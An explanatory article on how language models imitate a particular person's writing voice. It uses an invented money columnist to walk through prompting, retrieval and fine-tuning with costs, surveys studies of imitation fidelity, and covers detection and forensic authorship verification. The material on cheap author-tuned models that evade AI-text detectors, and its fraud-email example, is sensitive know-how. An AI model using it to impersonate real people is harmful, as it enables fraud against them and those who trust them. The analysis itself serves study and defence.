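# Consent, impersonation and authorship when language models write in a particular person's voice

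## What it means for a model to write as someone

A written voice is the recognisable way a person writes: their choice of words, the rhythm of their sentences, how they argue and the subjects they return to. People have long borrowed one another's voices in parody, forgery and ghostwriting, in which one person writes a text and agrees to let another publish it as their own. Language models, the software behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, can now imitate a voice too. Given a few samples of someone's prose, or everything they have published, a model can produce new text that sounds like them on subjects they may never have written about. The imitated writer is the person whose voice the model reproduces, whether or not they agreed to it.

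An invented case will serve as the example throughout. Joan Petrie has written a weekly column on household money for a regional newspaper for twenty years. She is dry, distrusts banks, quotes her father on debt, and ends each column with a chore for the reader. Her archive runs to about a thousand columns of 800 words. Now suppose that people build models on those columns and put them to four uses:

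- Petrie drafts with one. She types in her three points, gets back 800 words, edits them and files the column under her own name, with no note to readers.
- Her newspaper, without asking her, sells subscribers a chat service called "Advice from Joan Petrie". A line under the title explains that software writes the answers.
- A stranger copies her columns from the paper's website and emails her editor as Petrie, asking him to send her next fee to a new bank account.
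- Petrie dies, leaving no instructions on the matter, and her family carries on the column as a newsletter that a model writes. Each issue carries a label to that effect.

Newspapers have already published text that a model wrote in a particular person's voice. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the Italian columnist Beppe Severgnini answered an AI-written attack on his book by publishing a tongue-in-cheek rebuttal that he had ChatGPT write in his own voice. In 2024 the London Standard ran a review of a Van Gogh exhibition by an AI version of its late art critic Brian Sewell. TheWrap reported that the paper meant the stunt to provoke discussion about AI and journalism.

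### Four acts under one phrase

"Writing as Joan Petrie" can mean imitating her style, using her name, stating opinions as if they were hers, or deceiving a reader about where a text came from. A model can do any one of these while doing little or none of the others.

Style is the measurable part of a voice, including word frequencies, punctuation and sentence patterns. If a blogger asks a model for a post on pension fees in Petrie's style and publishes it without a byline or any mention of her, the post is unlabelled pastiche. Regular readers of her column may find it oddly familiar, but it makes no claim about its source.

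Text can carry a person's name and have nothing of the person in it. Joan Petrie's newspaper could sell a blank spreadsheet as the "Joan Petrie Budget Planner." The writing assistant Grammarly came close to this. Carleton College's *Grammarly Revisited* describes its "expert review" tool crediting John Dewey with inspiring the advice to add a modern example.

A model can attribute an opinion to a columnist without using her style or her name. If her newspaper's help page reads "Our money columnist would fix your mortgage rate now", in flat prose and under a notice that software wrote it, the page still credits her with a view, and she may hold the opposite one. The Sewell review imitated his style and also credited him with a judgement of an exhibition he never saw.

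Deception about the source is the oldest of the four and needs the least writing. The FBI's page *Business Email Compromise* describes scams in which criminals send a message that appears to come from a known source. In one example, a chief executive seems to ask her assistant to buy dozens of gift cards and email back the serial numbers, which takes only two bland lines. Such a message has to use someone's name or address to mislead the reader about who sent it, but it doesn't need any style or opinion. From here on, impersonation means presenting text as coming from a person who did not write or approve it, so that a reader believes it came from them. Petrie's own drafts fall outside that definition because she approved them, even if her readers believe that she composed every sentence.

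So the technology does not determine which act takes place. The same model could write the anonymous pastiche, the labelled newsletter and the fraudulent email, and the fraudster might have written the email without a model.

### How a language model produces text

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a word, about three quarters of an English word on average. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, which developers set by training the model on existing text. Training compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, then shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Today's leading models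 have upwards of a trillion parameters and are trained on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines.

The output of one step can be written as

p(next token | text so far; θ)

where θ stands for the parameters. Take the opening "The best thing to do with a credit card is". A general model will put most of its probability on something like "pay off the balance every month". Petrie would have written "freeze it in a block of ice, as my father did". Giving the model her voice means moving probability from the first kind of continuation to the second, and there are two places to do it: in the text so far, or in θ. Samples in the prompt and retrieval from an archive change the text so far. Further training changes θ.

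### Samples in the prompt

The simplest method, prompted imitation, is to paste some of the person's writing into the request and ask for more in the same style. The model's parameters don't change. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave models five samples by an ordinary writer of emails, blogs, news or forum posts, plus a summary of what the new text should contain. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, gave far more help to models imitating 50 well-known authors. For each author, the models received 20 excerpts from across the author's work, a description of the author's voice prepared by doctoral students in English literature, and a detailed account of the content.

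The method requires a few pages of text and the ability to use a chatbot. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the cost of generating 100,000 words this way at about $3. Anyone who can read Petrie's column can do it, so the stranger can imitate her nearly as well as her employer can. But he doesn't have her email, and her notes to her editor may be nothing like the columns she writes for the public.

### Retrieval from an archive

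A thousand columns make an expensive prompt, and most of them have no bearing on any one question. Retrieval puts a search step in front of the model. *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025) gives the standard form:

ŷ = M(x, R(x, P, k))

Here x is the request, P is the archive of the person's past texts, R is a search tool that returns the k most relevant of them, and M is the model, which writes the answer ŷ with those texts in its prompt. When a subscriber asks the newspaper's service about student loans, the software finds Petrie's four columns on the subject and adds them to the prompt without the subscriber seeing either step.

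Retrieval is well suited to keeping an answer close to what the person has written, but less so to reproducing their style. *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026) points out that retrieval determines which samples the model is given but provides little guidance on what to take from them. A column that matches on topic may also be untypical of the person's writing. The paper proposes first extracting a written profile of the person's style that a human can read and correct. The profile covers 28 aspects in seven categories, from word choice upwards.

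A publisher can let a chatbot search its archive without licensing the archive for training. The New York Post's chatbot Hamilton runs on Google's cloud service and searches the paper's articles, including new ones within seconds of publication. The Post does not license the articles to train Google's models, according to Axios' *New York Post launches "Hamilton" AI chatbot* (2026). A retrieval system can also quote a person instead of imitating them. Rebind, a reading service, commissions hours of commentary on great books from scholars and inserts it word for word, with attribution, into conversations with readers, as Rebind's Kaag explained in Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*.

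All this requires a searchable archive and someone with the technical skill to connect the search to a model. Petrie's newspaper has both. Most of the running cost comes from longer prompts. If Petrie withdraws a column, the paper can delete it from the archive and the service will stop drawing on it.

### Further training on the person's texts

Fine-tuning produces an author-tuned model by continuing a model's training on one person's writing, which shifts its parameters towards that person's habits. Chakrabarty and colleagues tuned one for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works as e-books, converted them to plain text and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe what happens in each passage, then trained the model to produce the original passage from the description and the author's name. After enough examples, the model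 could take a description of something the author never wrote and write it in that author's style. Expert readers preferred human imitators to prompted models, but tuning reversed that preference.

Tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The trained writers in the study would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. This comparison somewhat overstates the savings, because the lower figure covers only raw text, which a person must still steer and edit into a book.

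Across the 30 authors, Chakrabarty and colleagues found no systematic link between the amount of training text and readers' preference for the tuned model's writing. But even the smallest collection consisted of published books, so the finding is weak evidence about somebody who leaves behind a few hundred emails. Dhillon himself, in the University of Michigan School of Information's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), partly attributed the model's trouble with the novelist Tony Tulathimutte to his having written fewer books. Wang and colleagues ruled out tuning for ordinary people because most supply too few samples and because a separate model for every user is costly to maintain. That cost matters much less to a newspaper that wants to imitate one columnist than to a company with millions of users.

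Cheaper methods have also weakened it. The commonest is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small added set. A model stores its parameters in large grids of numbers, or matrices. LoRA replaces each matrix W with

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a fixed scaling factor and B and A are two thin matrices, the only parts that training changes. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With B 16 columns wide and A 16 rows high, the two hold about 131,000 between them, less than one per cent. The pair, called an adapter, is small enough to store and swap like a file, and one server can keep many adapters in memory beside a single copy of the original model. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets and falls behind when the data outgrow the adapter. Those tests used instructions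 and reasoning problems, not one person's prose, but Petrie's archive is small by the same standard. In *AuthorMix* (2026), training an adapter for one author on a model of eight billion parameters took about two hours on a single graphics processor.

Petrie's 800,000 words come to roughly 1.1 million tokens. At the $25 per million that OpenAI charged for tuning GPT-4o, one pass over her life's work would have cost about $27. *When Detection Fails* (2025) describes a graphical interface that people without technical training could use to do this. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026 and will end new training jobs for the remaining ones on January 6, 2027. Other firms still sell the service, though customers of Thinking Machines have to write some code. Its *Models & Pricing* lists LoRA training at about $0.40 per million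 tokens for the cheapest model, GPT-OSS-20B, and $32 for the most expensive, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro, so one pass over Petrie's archive would cost between about 44 cents and $35.

An author-tuned model is harder to amend than an archive, because removing one column generally means retraining the model without it. But some methods imitate an author without producing a tuned model. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents one that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It measures the gap between the model's prediction and the author's actual next token at each point in a sample, estimates how training on that gap would have changed the current prediction, and adds the change directly to the model's scores. The method roughly equalled ordinary fine-tuning in tests that covered only headlines, paper titles and tweets.

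### Two questions about any use

Whether the imitated writer agreed to this use is independent of whether the reader knows that a model wrote the words, whichever method produced the text. "The reader" means whoever the text addresses, such as the editor who receives the stranger's email or the public that reads a column. Petrie's editor may know how she drafts while her subscribers do not.

Suspecting that a model helped write a column is also different from knowing it, since readers can have doubts whether or not a model had any part in the writing. Roush (2026), in *Readers wonder if AI has taken over a biz columnist's writing*, reports that readers of Evan Ramstad, a business columnist at the Minneapolis Star Tribune, began to wonder about his authorship after he wrote that AI was not going to kill people.

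The table places the four uses as described above, but different facts would change their positions. A note under Petrie's column would move it one cell to the left, and a signed instruction in her will would move the newsletter to the top row.

| Did the imitated writer agree? | The reader knows | The reader does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Petrie's column, if she adds a note about the model | Petrie's column as she files it, with no note |
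| No | The newspaper's "Advice from Joan Petrie", with its line about software | The stranger's email to her editor |
| She never said | The family's newsletter, with its label | The same newsletter, if the family drops the label |

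## How closely models can reproduce a person's writing

Researchers judge imitations mainly by asking people to choose between texts or by using software to measure how far apart two texts are in style. In one experiment, trained writers preferred the imitation by a model tuned on a well-known author's work to a human imitator's about three times in four. In another, software compared AI-written product reviews with the writing of the customers they imitated, and five of six leading models almost never passed as the same person. Much of the gap between these results comes from differences in how the models learned the voice, whose voice it was and what counted as success.

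### Choices and distances

In the human test, a reader sees a passage by the real author and two imitations whose source isn't disclosed, then says which imitation is closer in voice. Nobody has to define style beforehand, so the reader can judge by anything they notice. But the test only ranks the two imitations, so the one the reader picks may still be poor.

The software test relies on a style embedding, which turns a text into a list of numbers, usually several hundred. A neural network computes the list. Its developers train it on texts by many people until texts by one person tend to get similar lists and texts by different people get dissimilar ones. Each list works like an arrow pointing in some direction, and the angle between two arrows stands for the difference in style. The usual measure is cosine distance:

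d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. A distance of 0 means the arrows point the same way. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and two of Joan Petrie's columns had the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3). Both arrows have length 5 and a · b is 24, so the distance is 1 − 24/25, or 0.04. Another columnist's piece at (5, 0) would be at a distance of 0.40 from Petrie's first column.

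The calculation takes little compute and gives the same answer every time. However, a short distance between a model's text and Petrie's does not show whether the model learned her writing habits or copied her sentences.

### Well-known authors and human judges

Chakrabarty and colleagues asked language models and 28 trained writers to imitate the same authors. The writers, mostly from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing, chose authors from a list of 50 that included Margaret Atwood, Han Kang and Ernest Hemingway. They received $75 for each passage of up to 450 words and worked from the same excerpts, style description and content summary as the models. Three writers imitated each author. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote one passage per author from a prompt, which made 150 pairs of one human and one AI passage. Versions of GPT-4o tuned to individual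 authors then wrote one passage for each of 30 living authors. Each of these passages was paired with all three human imitations of its author, which made another 90 pairs.

The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers in the United States and Britain judged the pairs without knowing where the passages came from. For fidelity, they saw the author's original passage and picked the closer imitation. For quality, they saw only the pair and picked the better-written text. The table gives the share of pairs that the AI text won, with the odds ratio in brackets.

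| Who judged, and what | Prompted models | Author-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, fidelity | 28% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| Trained writers, quality | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| General readers, fidelity | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |
| General readers, quality | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |

The odds ratios are easy to misread. An odds ratio of 8.16 sounds like eight wins for every loss, but the true figure is about three. The statistical model enters each judgement twice, once for each text in the pair. If the AI text wins a share p of its pairs, the odds that a reader picks it are p/(1 − p), and the odds for the human text are (1 − p)/p. Dividing the first expression by the second gives

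odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)]²

With p = 0.74, the fraction is 0.74/0.26, or about 2.85, and its square is about 8.1. Solving the same formula for p gives the table's percentages for prompted models.

Tuning therefore changed the trained writers' verdict completely on fidelity and more modestly on quality. The general readers' near-even split, 51% for prompted models, is weak evidence that they found the two imitations equally close, because they barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.10 on that question, against 0.58 for the trained writers.

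One of the passages shows what the trained writers disliked in prompted text. In the original, by the novelist Tony Tulathimutte, a man called Kant comes out by email to everyone he knows and gets a mild response. Prompted GPT-4o compared Kant's following weeks to an overcooked noodle. Two of the three expert judges criticized the simile, and all three preferred the human imitator's version. The tuned model described the replies as amounting to "a turbocharged Like button", and all three judges preferred its version to the same human text.

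AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a machine wrote something, also flagged far fewer passages after tuning. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the tuned ones (one of 30). GPTZero, another detector, flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the tuned ones. Neither flagged any human passage at the strict threshold the researchers set. Before tuning, trained writers tended to reject the passages that Pangram scored as most machine-like, and the density of clichés explained about 16% of that link. After tuning, the share explained by clichés was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

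Some authors were much harder to imitate than others. The tuned model won more than half of the fidelity comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors, with a median of 83%. It won 98% for Roxane Gay but only 13 of 72 for Tulathimutte, even though readers as a whole slightly preferred its Tulathimutte text on quality. But each author's rate rests on one AI passage, and general readers supplied 63 of every 72 judgements. With a second passage, Tulathimutte might have ranked much higher. The average across the 30 authors is much more reliable than the figure for any one of them.

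The researchers generated a new passage whenever a tuned model repeated an author's words or left out part of the required content. They also had GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward or illogical phrasing. The results therefore describe lightly corrected output, though anyone producing text for publication would probably do the same.

A larger qualification is that the AI passages were compared only with other imitations, never with the author's own writing. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper on the same experiment, explains that judges might have recognised the original or found it with a web search. A 74% win rate shows that a tuned model can beat a talented young writer at sounding like Atwood, but not whether Atwood's regular readers would take the result for hers.

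### What the judges looked for

The companion paper examines the reasons judges gave for their choices. It uses an earlier group of 131 general readers and decides each pair by majority vote. On quality, the trained writers preferred the human text in 82.7% of pairs when the AI text came from a prompted model, but preferred the AI text in 62.2% of pairs when it came from a tuned model. After tuning, the difference between the trained writers and the 131 general readers was no longer significant. The difference was significant with the larger group of 516 general readers, who favoured the tuned text by a wider margin than the trained writers did.

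The explanations suggest that the two groups were often judging different things. General readers praised text that flowed well or was easy to follow. One of them, reading an imitation of David Foster Wallace, asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long", though very long sentences are typical of his style. The experts wrote longer explanations and more often pointed to particular lines, the narrator's perspective or the way an image worked. A general reader's preference for a text is therefore poor evidence that it captures a difficult author's voice, though it is better evidence of what would please a newspaper's subscribers.

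A few weeks later, 21 of the writers gave hour-long interviews about choices they now knew had favoured AI. One was "pretty horrified" and had expected to be better at telling the difference. Another worried that looking mainly for readability had led them to pick the easier text over the more unusual one. Others pointed to the amount of data behind the model, or contrasted its instant polish with their own slow revision. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. But to prepare them, the interviewers had given each writer 15 pairs in which the AI text had always won. In ten pairs it had beaten the writer's own work, and in the other five the writer had chosen it. This selection probably shocked the writers more than a balanced set would have.

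### A hundred product reviewers and six models

A fraudster or employer would usually want to imitate an ordinary person rather than a Nobel laureate. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested how well models could imitate Amazon customers. From 2,144 people who had each written at least six reviews, they selected the 100 whose reviews were most consistent in style. They took six reviews by each person, each about 700 words long and on a different type of product, and split them into two sets of three. Given one set, a model wrote a review of a product type that was missing from it. The researchers used two prompts. In one they simply asked for the same style, and in a longer one they mentioned sentence rhythm, vocabulary, detail and tone, and told the model not to copy sentences or phrases. With two sets, two prompts, 100 people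 and six models, this produced 2,400 reviews.

To define a successful impersonation, Gupta and Ishihara first measured the distances between real reviews. They compared six embedding networks and kept the best, which its developers had trained on Reddit posts. Two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. A random same-person pair was closer than a random different-person pair about 96% of the time. A threshold of 0.2648 best separated the two groups, though imperfectly, so they counted a generated review as a successful impersonation if it fell within that distance of the samples.

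| Model | Reviews within the same-author threshold |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

The models did poorly even though the test conditions favoured them. The chosen customers' own reviews were only 0.13 apart on average, so a model's reviews could be about twice as far from the samples and still fall within the threshold of 0.2648. Yet every model except Gemini produced reviews that were, on average, farther from the samples than different people's reviews are from each other. The longer prompt made little difference for most models and made Grok's results markedly worse.

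The six models were asked to write as 100 different people, but each model's own habits seem to have interfered with the imitation. Gupta and Ishihara trained a simple classifier to identify which of seven sources, the six models or a human, had written a review. Using only counts of words and word pairs, it was right about 87% of the time.

### When closeness comes from copying

Gemini's exceptional 32.5% seems to reflect copying from the samples it had read. Gupta and Ishihara counted the sentences in each model's reviews that exactly matched sentences in the samples. Gemini reproduced 743 under the simple prompt and 690 under the prompt that forbade copying, or between three and four per review on average. The other models each reproduced between 1 and 47 under either prompt.

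Some matching is normal, because people repeat themselves. The researchers compared each customer's two sets of real reviews and found 58 identical sentences across all 100 people. They also measured shared three-word phrases with the Jaccard score, which divides the number of phrases two sentences share by the number of distinct phrases in the pair. A score of 1 means the two sentences contain the same phrases. The closest match for each customer averaged 0.33 between their own reviews, and above 0.90 between Gemini's reviews and the samples.

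In many other sentences, Gemini changed only the subject. Where a customer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", Gemini wrote "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". The embedding correctly scores such a sentence as close because it keeps most of the customer's words and rhythm. But the score is no evidence that Gemini could write a new sentence in the same voice. The 32.5% therefore measures imitation and reuse together, in unknown proportions. Gupta and Ishihara consider Claude's second place the more credible sign of stylistic imitation, although Claude succeeded in only one review in 40.

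A model can also repeat too few of a person's phrases, since stock phrases are part of a voice. Apart from Gemini, the models mostly shared fewer phrases with a customer's reviews than the customer's own reviews shared with each other. Petrie's readers expect her to mention her father when she writes about debt, and a ban on reusing her phrases could remove him. A sensible target is about as much overlap as the person's own texts have with each other.

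Copying does not explain the tuned models' success with well-known authors. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much of each AI passage consisted of phrases found in the author's books. The share ranged from zero for five authors to 10.2% for Kazuo Ishiguro. Some of those words also appeared in the content summary the model had to follow.

The distinction hardly matters to the stranger who writes to Petrie's editor, since a pasted sentence of hers sounds exactly like her, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether a model could continue her column.

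### Why consistent writers are easier to imitate

Customers whose own reviews were most alike were the easiest to imitate. Gupta and Ishihara compared the spread of each person's six reviews with the distance between those reviews and the imitations. The correlation was 0.66 for Gemini, 0.51 for Claude, and between 0.38 and 0.45 for GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and Grok. DeepSeek's 0.23 was not statistically significant. How unusual a person's style was compared with everyone else's made no reliable difference to how easy it was to imitate.

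Consistency should help because someone who reads three similar reviews can see which habits stay the same. If one is chatty, one is terse and one is a list of complaints, it is hard to tell how a fourth should sound. By this reasoning, Petrie would be easy to imitate, because all her columns have the same length, audience and ending.

But part of the correlation between consistency and success may come from the geometry of the embedding. If a person's reviews are scattered, no new text can be close to all of them, however good the imitation. Gupta and Ishihara switched to other measures for subject matter because two quantities from one embedding may be related "partly by construction". That concern also applies to consistency, which they measured in the same embedding as success.

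### Emails, news, blogs and forum posts

Wang and colleagues tested how closely models could imitate four kinds of everyday writing: emails by 150 Enron employees, news stories by 50 journalists, and posts by 100 bloggers and 100 Reddit users. They generated more than 40,000 texts with each of six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Their main measure was authorship verification, in which software decides whether the same person wrote two texts. They also repeated the experiment with four of the models, giving each only a summary of the content and no writing samples.

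| Type of writing | Passed with five samples | Passed with no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Email | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Forum posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

Models scored almost perfectly when imitating journalists and poorly when imitating bloggers, but the journalist scores must largely reflect something other than style. A model that had never seen a journalist's work still passed as that journalist at least 93% of the time (right-hand column). The verification software was most likely responding to subject matter, because the summary supplied it and journalists tend to cover their own beats. Giving the model writing samples raised the pass rate by only a few points for news and about 11 for email.

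The effect of the samples is clearer in a second test, in which Wang and colleagues had other software name the five likeliest authors of each text from everyone in the collection. For email, the right person made the list for 56 to 62% of texts when the models had samples and 27 to 29% when they did not. For blogs, samples raised the figure from between 16 and 20% to between 38 and 44%. A model evidently picks up something of a person's manner from five samples. Even so, GPTZero classed most of the output as machine-written, and fewer than one in a thousand of GPT-4o's imitation news stories passed as human.

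The models did little better with ten writing samples than with two, and they did worse when the samples were on the same topic as the new text. The right person was on the five-name list for 36% of emails with topic-matched samples, compared with 69% with random ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that a narrow set of samples shows too little variety for a model to pick up a person's habits. This is a concern for services such as "Advice from Joan Petrie", which choose their samples by topic.

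### Why the results differ

Tuning a model on an author's writing makes the biggest difference and produces the most impressive results, though neither Wang and colleagues nor Gupta and Ishihara tested models tuned this way. Prompting alone produces an imperfect imitation that an attentive judge can detect. Trained writers preferred the human imitator to prompted models by a wide margin, which broadly agrees with the results from software.

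Tuning also uses far more text. The Amazon experiment gave each model about 2,100 words. In the experiment with well-known authors, tuning used on average 583 times as many tokens as prompting, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the method and how much from the extra text. More text alone seems not to be enough, since going from two samples to ten helped so little. Petrie's archive has about 1.1 million tokens, more than the 0.89 million in the smallest training set from the experiment with well-known authors. The stranger could collect the same columns from the website, but he would have to tune a model on them to get the same benefit.

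A writer's fame may also make them easier to imitate. A general model's training data probably includes Hemingway's work and thousands of pages about him, but not the writing of a particular Amazon customer. Prompted models had this advantage with all 50 authors, yet expert judges still preferred the human imitations. None of these experiments included a writer of intermediate fame, such as a regional columnist.

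The two studies also measured different things. In one, readers chose the closer of two imitations, so one imitation always won. The other used an embedding to test whether a text was close enough to pass as the person's own, and every imitation could fail. Neither team applied the other's test. A tuned model's passage might beat a human imitator's and still miss the embedding threshold. Gupta and Ishihara warn that a text that fails statistically may still deceive an ordinary reader who isn't looking closely.

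All the experiments used short texts, too. In *a simple question about ai and art*, Mauk asks why attempts to prove AI's literary ability so often rely on "short, vibe-based excerpts". His examples are the experiment with well-known authors and a New York Times quiz. More than 86,000 readers took the quiz and 54% preferred the AI text, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. Dhillon told the University of Michigan School of Information that he was "fairly confident" the result on style would hold for novels, because voice shows up quickly.

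He is probably right about rhythm and word choice, which appear in every paragraph. Other parts of a voice show only across a longer stretch of writing. An 800-word column is not much longer than the passages in these experiments, so a tuned model might well produce one convincing Petrie column. But it might also quote her father in every column for a year, and a test of single passages would not catch that. Chakrabarty and colleagues and Wang and colleagues told the models what each text should contain. Petrie supplies her own three points when she drafts, so those experiments resemble her situation fairly well. Her family's newsletter would need a model that could also work out what she would have said, and success at matching her style is no evidence that a model can do this.

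The newest models in these experiments date from the turn of 2026, and newer ones now exist. The model that readers preferred, a tuned GPT-4o, is older than that. OpenAI is closing its tuning service, so most people would have to start from another model, and the win rates above are only a rough guide to how well it would do. *Experiments With Fable’s Fiction* describes a writer giving Anthropic's more recent Claude Fable all of his short stories and asking for one in his style, and it prints the comic story that resulted. One story without a blind comparison cannot show whether Fable imitates better than its predecessors. A model that is stronger in general may not imitate better, since GPT 5.2 Pro was among the strongest models available when Gupta and Ishihara ran their test, and it scored zero.

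## Telling an imitation from the person's own text

An AI-text detector tests only whether a machine wrote the email about Joan Petrie's new bank account, and authorship verification tests only whether Petrie wrote it. To find out who did write it, her editor would need what researchers call authorship attribution, which is harder than either because the writer could be almost anyone.

A detector's result can be correct about whether a human or a machine wrote a text and still mislead an editor about whether the text is authentic. If the stranger typed the email himself, a detector will correctly classify it as human writing, but the email is still a fraud. If Petrie drafted a column with a model, the detector may correctly classify it as machine writing, even though she approved every line. The editor mainly needs authorship verification, which forensic linguists were doing in criminal cases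 long before chatbots existed.

### From a similarity score to a probability

Verification starts with texts known to be the person's own, in this case Petrie's emails rather than her columns. Software scores how similar the disputed email is to the known ones, for instance by counting the short strings of letters they share. A score of 0.4 means little on its own, because nobody can yet tell whether that is high or low for two emails by the same person.

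Calibration supplies the missing scale. The analyst runs the same software on many pairs of texts whose authors are certain, some pairs by one person and some by two, and sees how often each score turns up in each group. Suppose that scores like the disputed email's turn up in one of every 500 same-author pairs and in one of every five different-author pairs. The likelihood ratio divides the first frequency by the second:

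LR = P(score | same author) / P(score | different authors) = 0.002 / 0.2 = 0.01

So the score is 100 times as likely if someone other than Petrie wrote the email. A ratio above 1 favours Petrie, a ratio below 1 favours someone else, and a ratio near 1 is weak evidence either way. Analysts usually fit a smooth curve to the pairs instead of counting them. They often report the ratio's logarithm, which is positive when the evidence favours the same author and negative when it favours a different one. In base 10, a ratio of 0.01 becomes −2.

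The likelihood ratio is not the probability that Petrie wrote the email. To get that, the editor also needs the odds he would have given before anyone examined the style, based on the sender's address, the nature of the request and what he knows of her. If he would have put the odds at 9 to 1 that the message was genuine, then

new odds = prior odds × LR = 9 × 0.01 = 0.09

Odds of 0.09 to 1 are a probability of 0.09/1.09, or about 8%. If Petrie had mentioned on the phone that she was changing banks, he would have started with odds of 999 to 1 that the email was hers, and the same ratio would have left a 91% chance that it was.

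The bottom half of the ratio assumes that the stranger was writing as themselves, as the different authors in the calibration pairs were, but this stranger is trying to write as Petrie. Suppose a second email has a high score, of a kind found in half of same-author pairs and one in 100 different-author pairs. The ratio is 50, which looks like good evidence that Petrie wrote it. But if one in four deliberate imitations also scored that high, the ratio against an imitator would be only 2.

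### Killers who wrote as their victims

*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) lists four murder cases that involved deliberate imitation. The killers of Danielle Jones in 2001 and Jenny Nicholl in 2005 texted the victims' families from the victims' phones. In the Nicholl case, the forensic linguist Tim Grant and two colleagues later built a measure of similarity between texts. Grant explains in *How text-messaging slips can help catch murderers* that pairs of Nicholl's own messages differed significantly less than pairs with one message by her and one by her killer, David Hodgson. The disputed messages were closer to Hodgson's style than to Nicholl's.

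In January 2009 Christopher Birks murdered his wife, Amanda, at their home in Stoke-on-Trent. According to Grant's *TXT 4N6*, Birks then sent texts from her phone to disguise when and how she had died. Slides published by NIST, the American standards agency, summarise Grant's analysis of 18 features of the couple's texting. Amanda wrote "wen" for "when", while Christopher wrote "wiv" for "with" and "dnt" for "don't". Grant concluded that Christopher had written the disputed messages.

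Jamie Starbuck imitated his wife more carefully. After killing Debbie Starbuck, he emailed her family and friends as her for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. A simple count of semicolons could have suggested that she wrote the emails. But Zeng and Nini explain that the two used semicolons for different grammatical purposes, and the linguists on the case could tell his from hers. CREST, a British centre for security research, calls the semicolons pivotal to showing that he wrote the emails.

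An analyst who already suspects the husband may too readily take a semicolon as a sign of his writing. In *The Starbuck Case*, Grant and Grieve (2022) describe taking separate roles in the analysis to guard against this kind of bias.

Starbuck could copy only what he had noticed. A language model can draw on every feature of the samples in its prompt, so we might expect it to reproduce the person's use of semicolons.

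### Prompted imitations against six methods

Zeng and Nini tested this with GPT-4o and three collections of everyday writing: emails by 76 Enron employees, text and chat messages by 46 people, and tweets by 60. In each collection they took one person's text and had the model rewrite it in the manner of the others, so that every imitation had the same content. They tried four ways of prompting:

- a one-sentence instruction with samples of the person's writing
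- a two-step method in which the model first wrote its own detailed instructions
- a role as an expert mimic, with a checklist covering punctuation, rare words, typing errors and the like
- a longer procedure in which the model drew up three plans, voted for one, wrote five drafts and voted again

Zeng and Nini then tested the results with six verification methods. Three use features that an analyst can inspect: shared nine-character strings, closeness to the person's texts compared with other people's, and the person's habitual grammar. For these three, Zeng and Nini replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with grammatical labels so that subject matter could not affect the score. The other three, AdHominem, LUAR and STAR, are neural networks that process the full text.

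The methods rejected most of the imitations. Log-likelihood ratios were overwhelmingly negative across all three collections, most strongly for tweets and least for emails. STAR rejected the imitations most decisively, while AdHominem's scores clustered near zero and so were seldom decisive either way. No prompt consistently beat the others, and the elaborate prompts did no better than the single-sentence one.

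Some methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than ordinary texts by other people. On the Enron emails, LUAR's rate of correct rejection was 69% higher for imitations, and the rate for a method based on shared character strings was 40% higher. This is probably because the imitations were less repetitive than human writing. They used a larger share of distinct words, were less predictable and shrank less when compressed. Zeng and Nini also suspect that STAR and LUAR were reacting partly to machine-written text in general. If so, these methods might also reject a genuine email that Petrie had polished with a chatbot.

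The 69% is less impressive than it sounds. A rate cannot exceed 100%, so LUAR must have correctly rejected at most 59% of ordinary emails by other people, which is poor for a tool that might support evidence in court. The neural networks may also have relied partly on subject matter, because each imitation contained somebody else's news. Wang and colleagues gave their models a summary of what each text should contain, and their email imitations nearly always passed. A fraudster who writes about the victim's usual business would probably get a result between those of the two studies.

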